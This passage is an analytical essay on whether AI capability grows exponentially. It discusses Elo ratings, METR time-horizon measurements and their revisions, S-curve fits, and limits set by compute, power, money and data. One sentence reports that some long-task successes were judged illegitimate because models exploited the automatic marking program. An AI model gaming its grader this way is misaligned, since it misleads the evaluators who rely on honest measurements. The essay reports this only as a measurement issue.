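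Thorstad then argues that if intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This is true when intelligence depends on the logarithm of computing power, but not when it follows a power law. Suppose intelligence is proportional to C^γ, where C is computing power and doubles every year. Intelligence then doubles every 1/γ years, which is still exponential growth. It doubles every two years if γ = 0.5, and every twenty years if γ = 0.05.

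The existing data don't show which formula is right. Thompson and colleagues fitted both straight lines and power laws to the same five fields, and the two matched the data about equally well. The power-law exponents ranged from 0.02 to 0.11, so if computing power doubled every year, performance would double every 9 to 50 years. Thorstad's claim is too strong as mathematics, but returns this low would still make an explosion from hardware growth alone very unlikely. An explosion would have to come from machines that also discovered much better methods.

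Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the further claim that machines would then improve themselves until they were many times more intelligent than people. Someone could accept all of his arguments and still expect AGI within a few decades.

### Points, odds and percentages

Thorstad also challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizons, which have kept doubling, are an obvious candidate. However, whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend entirely on the unit of measurement.

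Felten's readers raised this objection to his chess graph, and he discusses it in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). An Elo rating can be converted into odds, the ratio of the points a player is expected to win to those they are expected to lose. Each 400-point increase in rating multiplies the odds by ten.

| Rating advantage | Odds | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|
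| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Suppose a program gains 50 rating points a year while playing an opponent who never improves. Its rating rises linearly. Its odds rise by a third each year, which is exponential growth that doubles them about every 2.4 years. Its share of the points follows an S-curve, rising fastest when the players are equal and levelling off near 100%. All three descriptions are correct for the same games. Thompson and colleagues estimate that ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by about four.

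Felten accepts the mathematics but argues that the rating is the natural unit for chess. Chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. One reader replied that we can only rank players from weaker to stronger, so any number we attach to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this might be right for chess, but said that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a system misidentifies. Yet even progress on an error rate can be measured in two ways, since a fall from 2% to 1% is a drop of one percentage point and also halves the number of mistakes.

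For a business, the natural measure of progress may be money, and Ord allows that the value of AI could grow much faster than its technical scores. OpenAI has published graphs showing its computing power and revenue both roughly tripling each year, and has suggested that more computing power leads to more revenue. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord doubts this explanation because it would mean that revenue rises in exact proportion to computing power, a remarkable coincidence given how many other things affect sales. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much computing power the company can afford.

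### Passing a threshold

The argument from exponential growth depends on ability reaching the level that solves the problem, not on ability growing exponentially. That level is the same whatever unit we choose. For example, a program that beats the world champion has done so whether we measure its rating, odds of winning or share of the points.

Computer chess passed that threshold with linear gains. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan lists some milestones in his slides *Chess and Informatics*. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet two AI researchers, one of them John McCarthy, that no computer would defeat him by 1978. Levy won the bet, although he lost one game of the deciding match. A program first earned a master's rating in 1981, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997.

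When returns are logarithmic, the waiting-time formula changes slightly. Let G be the gap in rating points between the best program and the champion, and let g be the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so if computing power doubles every τ years,

wait = 3.3 × τ × G/g

A program rated 2,000 needs about 11 doublings of computing power to match a champion rated 2,800 if g = 242, or about 13 with the Deep Blue team's figure of 200. If computing power doubles every year, the program catches up in 11 to 13 years. Its operators would see it gain only 60 to 75 points a year, with no sudden acceleration, before it beat the best player in the world.

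People can badly misjudge such a threshold, as happened with Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at the game. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 19 years later. The computing power used by Go programs had roughly doubled every year since 1990, but it accounts for only about half of the variation in their ratings. A new search method also greatly improved the programs from 2006, and AlphaGo added neural networks.

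The threshold also has to lie below the best possible performance. Felten explains how to estimate this ceiling in chess, using the example of a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves in games of fifty moves each. This player makes one mistake every two games on average, so about half of the games contain no mistakes. Even a perfect opponent can only draw those games on average, so the player scores at least 25%, which means a rating at most 200 points below that of a perfect player. Using Regan's research on the error rates of the best programs, Felten put the ceiling at around 3,600 and expected progress to stop within a few years. The highest rating any human has achieved is 2,882, so computers had ample room to overtake people before reaching the ceiling.

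In weather forecasting, by contrast, more computing power probably can't reach some thresholds. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow quickly, so no computer is likely to predict the exact temperature on a particular afternoon three months ahead. Someone who uses the threshold reply for AGI has to argue that achieving AGI is more like beating Kasparov than like predicting that temperature. Human brains are good evidence that human-level performance is possible, but they don't show that present methods can achieve it.

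A more serious weakness is that nobody knows where AGI would lie on a scale like Elo, whereas Deep Blue's designers knew Kasparov's rating. If the gap in rating turns out to be twice as large as expected, the wait doubles, and the extra 11 doublings require about 2,000 times as much computing power. Kurzweil's defence against large errors fails here for the same reason as it does when the computation a problem requires grows exponentially with its size.

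### Software and understanding

An older objection is that no amount of computing power will bring AGI unless people learn how to program it. McCarthy made a version of it to Moravec in the 1970s. In 2000 Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, took it further in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge. He described a "reverse Moore's Law" in which software becomes slower and more bloated as computers become faster. He admitted this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved, but he thought the core techniques of software had failed to keep up with hardware.

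Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that software was also improving exponentially, only more slowly. In 1985, a speech recognition program cost $5,000 and knew 1,000 words. By 2001, a much more accurate one cost $50 and knew 100,000. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled every year.

Those figures support Lanier more than Kurzweil seems to have noticed. Over thirty years, doubling every year multiplies computing power by about a billion, while doubling every six years multiplies software productivity by 32. If programmers had to write the software for AGI by hand, its arrival date would depend on their productivity, and hardware growth would hardly matter. Kurzweil's main answer was that programmers could copy the brain's methods instead. He also mentioned neural networks and other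 self-organising methods, which can produce complex behaviour that their designers did not program step by step.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves renewed the objection in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their reasoning. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought that all three would require a great deal of new understanding, and that understanding does not grow exponentially. It comes in irregular steps and is slowed by what they called a "complexity brake", because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.

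Paul Allen and Mark Greaves compared simulating the brain to simulating a bird's flight. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they argued that a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because one must also know how the parts work together. They concluded that human-level AI was unlikely by 2045, the year Kurzweil had given for the singularity.

Kurzweil replied within days. *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) reproduces part of his reply, in which he complains that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, which he wrote partly to address the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* identifies the main disagreement as how fast the relevant understanding grows. Kurzweil thought it grew exponentially and would be sufficient by the time the hardware was ready. Neither side had a good measure of understanding,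 so their exchange could not settle the matter.

A few people rejected the assumption the two sides shared. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was thinking mostly of brain scans, but deep learning was soon a better example. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips won a leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers chose the network's structure and a training procedure, and the computer adjusted millions of numbers until the network classified the training images well, without the designers working out rules for telling a cat from a dog. Developers have since built language models in the same general way, at a far larger scale.

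Deep learning has greatly weakened the claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. Today's models translate, write programs and prove theorems, although researchers only partly understand how. Developers built these models without a detailed map of the brain, which Kurzweil had expected to be the main source of software. Because training uses computing power to produce software, hardware growth is now much more directly relevant to the problem than it was when Lanier and Allen were writing.

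Software has also improved faster than either side's arguments suggested. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for training falls by a factor of three each year, which means efficiency doubles about every eight months. Kurzweil's six-year figure was for the productivity of programmers, so this estimate doesn't show that he was wrong. But it does mean that algorithms have recently contributed almost as much as hardware and spending.

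However, progress has still required new ideas. Faster computers alone did not turn the neural networks of the 1980s into modern language models. Researchers also had to invent better structures, such as the transformer in 2017, and better training methods. The complexity brake may therefore still slow the research itself, if each new idea is harder to find than the last. McCarthy's joke about Newtons and Einsteins still has some force, but researchers now have far more computing power and a general method for turning it into ability.

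## Do the measurements show exponential progress in AI?

Computing power has clearly grown exponentially, but it is harder to show that the abilities of AI systems have too. People most often cite METR's chart of time horizons, the lengths of task that AI models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Time horizons have grown exponentially on software tasks that a program can mark, and the growth has sped up. Models do much worse on work that requires judgement, and nobody has yet measured their performance on it for long enough to show a trend.

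### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. METR then gives each AI model six attempts at each of the same tasks, and a program marks the results.

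The next step, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is to fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One can write it as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Every doubling of t divides the odds of success by the same factor.

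In spring 2026, METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks of about 12 hours with 50% success and tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two figures are enough to work out the rest of the curve relating success rate to task length.

| Time a person needs for the task | Predicted chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 91% |
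| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 6 hours | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date. The earlier steps do not use release dates, so the method does not build an exponential trend into the results, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

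A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model doesn't have an even chance on every 12-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

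### The trend from 2019 to 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method and reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. The paper predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

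In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the results.

| Models included | Doubling time with the 2025 tasks | Doubling time with the 2026 tasks | Growth per year with the 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

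(METR did not test the models from before 2023 again, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

The recent trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The new tasks and a slightly different set of models together shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

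The next table shows the later estimates for some leading models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
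| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR had too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the collection as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

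With so few hard tasks left, small decisions have large effects on the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Metavert reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR corrects the scores when it catches a model exploiting the marking program, but any cases it misses inflate the longest horizon estimates.

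Critics have also questioned whether the chart can rank models at all. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the latter model came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. This overlap is a good reason not to read much into the gap between two neighbouring points, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, because the horizon has grown more than 200-fold since GPT-4, far more than the error in any single estimate.

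*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November 2026, supports that distinction. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of the people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, METR has underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary expert, and that would affect the growth rate.

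METR published a new series on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adding much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new series are estimates.

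A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after the January revision, found the same pace, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 because part of the recent speed came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could increase spending on this training quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets. The new series shows no such slowdown by November 2026.

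A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week. At the latest pace, models would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, nearly three years before the deadline that Kwa and colleagues set. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach them in early 2028.

### An S-curve fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data fitted a levelling-off at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

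They do not give the curve's ceiling, but a logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In the data they used, the best models released just before and after the inflection date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be about 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues' result depends on fitting the horizon itself and minimising the squared error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. In the data Ge and colleagues used, GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has one of 173 minutes, so a 10% miss is about half a minute for the first and 17 minutes for the second. Once squared, the second miss counts about a thousand times as much. The last few models therefore determine nearly the whole shape of the curve, and the data from 2019 to 2023 hardly affect it.

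Measured this way, the S-curve fits far better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18 for the exponential. But METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 95% interval from 81 to 411 minutes, and a curve that passes within five minutes of such uncertain points is probably fitting noise. The uncertainty is also roughly proportional to the horizon, at about a factor of two either way for both weak and strong models, which is a reason to fit the logarithm of the horizon instead. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted by different methods is unfair.

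Another reason METR avoids logistic curves is that no one can locate the ceiling from the data until growth slows, a problem familiar from Sandberg and colleagues' work on epidemics.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, which has a better rationale than the single curve:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part is what a model gains from more data, larger size and ordinary training. The reasoning part is what it gains from training to reason at length before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. This part is zero for models without such training. Each part follows its own S-curve. Because the two parts multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the total rising after the base has started to level off.

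The researchers also analyze a simplified version with several such parts, whose inflection points come at regular intervals. They prove that the total grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then by a smaller and smaller percentage as each part levels off, and stops growing after the last. Their fit of the two-part model to METR's data put the inflection point for the base in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten, unless another breakthrough arrives.

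The single S-curve failed almost immediately. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, well above the implied ceiling, although its interval was wide enough to include 200 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the central estimate was 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking that figure literally, but even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. By November 2026, the best models had reached roughly 12 times the ceiling.

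The two-part model's prediction has not been much more accurate, since METR reports in its new series that doubling continued after the predicted plateau. The model's defenders could reply that a new breakthrough must have occurred. That reply would be testable only if they said in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

METR's original exponential was also wrong, but in the other direction. If time horizons had doubled every seven months, they would have grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to about six hours by July 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May. The exponential forecasts were as fragile as Ge and colleagues had argued, but they failed because growth sped up.

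### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. In October 2026 two statisticians at Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian, dropped this assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. On average, their versions predicted success on held-back tasks better than METR's method did on all 12 of their measures.

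Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, while outside that range it is close to the straight line that METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects models from the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same curves, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the observed exponential growth.

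Their model gives each AI an ability score that works much like a chess rating, because the odds of success depend on the difference between the AI's ability and the task's difficulty. When they rescaled these scores, they almost exactly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, with a correlation above 0.99. METR's chart can therefore be read as a rating that rises by about the same number of points every year. As with Felten's chess programs, the same progress is linear when measured in rating points and exponential when measured in another unit, here the length of tasks.

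Human working time has an advantage over a rating because it corresponds roughly to the size of the job someone could give a model. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that this is still not enough, because benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A small increase in score might reflect a large increase in real ability, or the opposite. For example, a model that can sometimes make scientific breakthroughs has already changed the world, and raising its success rate matters much less.

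If Lewis is right, "AI ability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning. The argument from exponential growth doesn't need that claim, as the history of computer chess shows, but no one can say where AGI falls on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than about 30 hours, where METR's earlier data ended. Horizons could jump from days to months with only a modest gain in ability if difficulty rises slowly there, or stall while models keep improving at the same rate if it rises steeply.

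### Training loss, combined scores and puzzles

Other measures avoid the problem of timing people. One is pretraining loss, a language model's prediction error before developers train it for particular uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published the past losses of its own models, measured on its own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

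More computing power is very unlikely to explain the change. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, making the loss fall seven times as fast means raising the yearly growth factor of computing power to the seventh power. Ord estimates that factor at 12, including better algorithms, so it would have to rise to about 36 million. OpenAI probably either found much better methods or trained its models on data more like the code it tests them on.

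Loss is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on how long people take to do a task, and developers can use it to track small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. But this record covers one company and one kind of text, and the faster period had lasted less than a year. The record is good evidence that progress in pretraining had not stalled, but, like the scaling laws, it can't show how close the models are to AGI.

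The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it uses the same family of statistics as their own work but does not convert ability into human time. A single test stops being useful once most models do well on it, but the index can track models for longer because it links easy tests to hard ones. However, its points have no obvious meaning outside the index, so a straight-line rise in the score could count as either linear or exponential progress.

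ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of them, and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

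This was very fast progress, but a score capped at 100% can't show a lasting exponential trend. People who expected the test to stay out of reach for years were wrong. The result shows that models can now handle a kind of novelty they couldn't handle in the spring, though not that they can handle every kind. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores comes entirely from the setup, so the test partly measures the software around the model.

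### Messy work and judgement

METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over every job. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Models did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The professionals METR timed also had little background on each task, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer.

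The November series includes a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The tasks are too few and the grades too coarse to calculate a doubling time for judgement.

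A likely cause of the difference is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. For example, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

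Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI to estimate time horizons on real tasks. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR-based estimates implied.

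Part of this gap may come from differences in whose working time is used to measure a task's length. If the companies' estimates assume employees who already know the project, a job that takes such a person 16 minutes might take one of METR's freelancers an hour or more. That could explain a constant gap, but not one that widens over a few months, as Naam says this one has.

OpenAI's report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), makes the slowdown less certain. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's tasks, each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.6. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, the horizon doubled a little more than twice in seven months, which is close to METR's pace. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide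 some of the progress. On this evidence, models are far weaker at real work than METR's chart suggests, but we can't yet tell whether they are also improving more slowly.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This kind of test is closer to the ordinary meaning of AGI than a time horizon is, but it covers one workplace at one moment, so it doesn't show a trend.

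Reliability is a separate obstacle. The curve that gives a success rate of 80% on 1.5-hour tasks and 50% on 12-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 45 seconds. This extrapolation is rough, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure such high success rates, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. METR does expect the horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If they do, the 99% horizon would need about ten doublings to grow from 45 seconds to 12 hours, which would take three years at one doubling every 3.6 months and nearly six at one every seven months. A person who needs 99% success may therefore have to wait years longer than someone who can check the work and try again.

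AGI also has to cover many kinds of work, and the horizon differs greatly between them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore manage week-long programming tasks but fail at other jobs that take people minutes.

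In some areas, the time people need for a task is a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tested models on understanding videos, human time hardly predicted whether the models would succeed. Other researchers have found the same weakness across a broad range of paid work. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may be the wrong scale altogether for robots. Most adults tie a shoelace in a few seconds, but that doesn't show how hard it is for a machine. Only the broader definitions of AGI include physical skill, but anyone who uses one of them can't predict when AGI will arrive by looking at a chart of software tasks.

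## What has to keep growing for progress in AI to continue?

A trend continues only while its causes do. Moore's law continued because chipmakers put ever more work into it, though people often cite it as if it ran by itself. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up the usual doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found research effort rising and output per researcher falling across a range of industries, products and firms.

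### Buying one exponential with another

The number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times in the same four decades. Each doubling of density therefore took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early level, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but each later one would have taken 15% longer than the last. Forty years would then have brought about ten doublings instead of 20, making chips a thousand times as dense instead of a million.

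OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) attributes this kind of decline partly to the growth of knowledge, since each generation of researchers has to learn more before reaching the frontier. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, the next one adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it's hardly surprising that it takes more people. The same dispute about units arose over chess ratings. With either unit, a forecaster who expects density to keep doubling has to expect the research effort to keep growing too.

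The AI researcher François Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, made this into a general law. Like Rescher, he thought that exponentially growing resources bring science only steady progress, which he attributed to important discoveries becoming harder to make. He illustrated this by simulating a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and cost. Researchers arrive one at a time with equal budgets, and each takes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that fits the budget. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

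Chollet described this decline as exponential, but the figures fall by 61% and then by 21%, and an exponential decline would be the same percentage each time. His simulation supports diminishing returns but doesn't show how steep they are. He also assumed a finite stock of discoveries, though he acknowledged that new ideas can open up new fields. He thought these openings would also become harder to find, but he had no data on this. He told readers to treat the model as something from a random blog.

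### Chips, power, money, data and algorithms

Progress in AI depends on at least five inputs, of which chips are the best documented. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. The capacity of the largest data centre has grown faster than the total, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count.

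Those chips need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. The world's power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average, so a demand of 10 gigawatts would exceed the entire supply on its ninth doubling. Computing power can double more times than that because newer chips do more computing per watt.

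Local shortages will arrive much sooner, because power stations and grid connections can take years to build. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could still train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Electric power was the tightest of the limits it considered, followed by chip production.

Money is a nearer limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building. Growth could continue, but it would depend on lenders and investors who expect to be repaid.

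AI revenue could repay them if it keeps growing. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covers. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their total grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth has sped up.

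Training data seemed likely to run out first. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Since then, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning and on text that models generate themselves. This eases the shortage of text, but it creates a need for new tasks whose answers a computer can check.

The last input is better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. No law of physics sets an obvious limit on this, but researchers have to find and test each improvement, and the tests use many of the same chips.

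### If spending stops growing

Spending is the easiest of these inputs to compare with a firm ceiling, the output of the world economy. Epoch AI has found that the cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months. Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that the world spends $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026, that world output is $120 trillion, and that total spending also doubles every 13 months.

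| Share of world output | Yearly spending | Doublings from 2026 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 1 | 1.1 years |
| 2.5%, about what the world spends on its armed forces | $3 trillion | 2.3 | 2.5 years |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 3.3 | 3.6 years |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 4.3 | 4.7 years |

If 5% is the most that investors and governments will pay, spending can keep doubling until about 2030. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of two, that date would move by only 13 months, and growth in the world economy would add a few months. Even a far larger budget would not postpone the limit for long.

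Progress would slow at that point but not stop. The performance of the leading supercomputers doubled every nine months, or 1.3 times a year, while their cost doubled 0.9 times a year. Cheaper computing accounted for the other 0.4 doublings. Better algorithms add a threefold gain each year, or 1.6 doublings.

| Doublings per year from | Present pace | Spending stops growing | Spending stops growing and algorithms improve half as fast |
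|---|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheaper computing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Better algorithms | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

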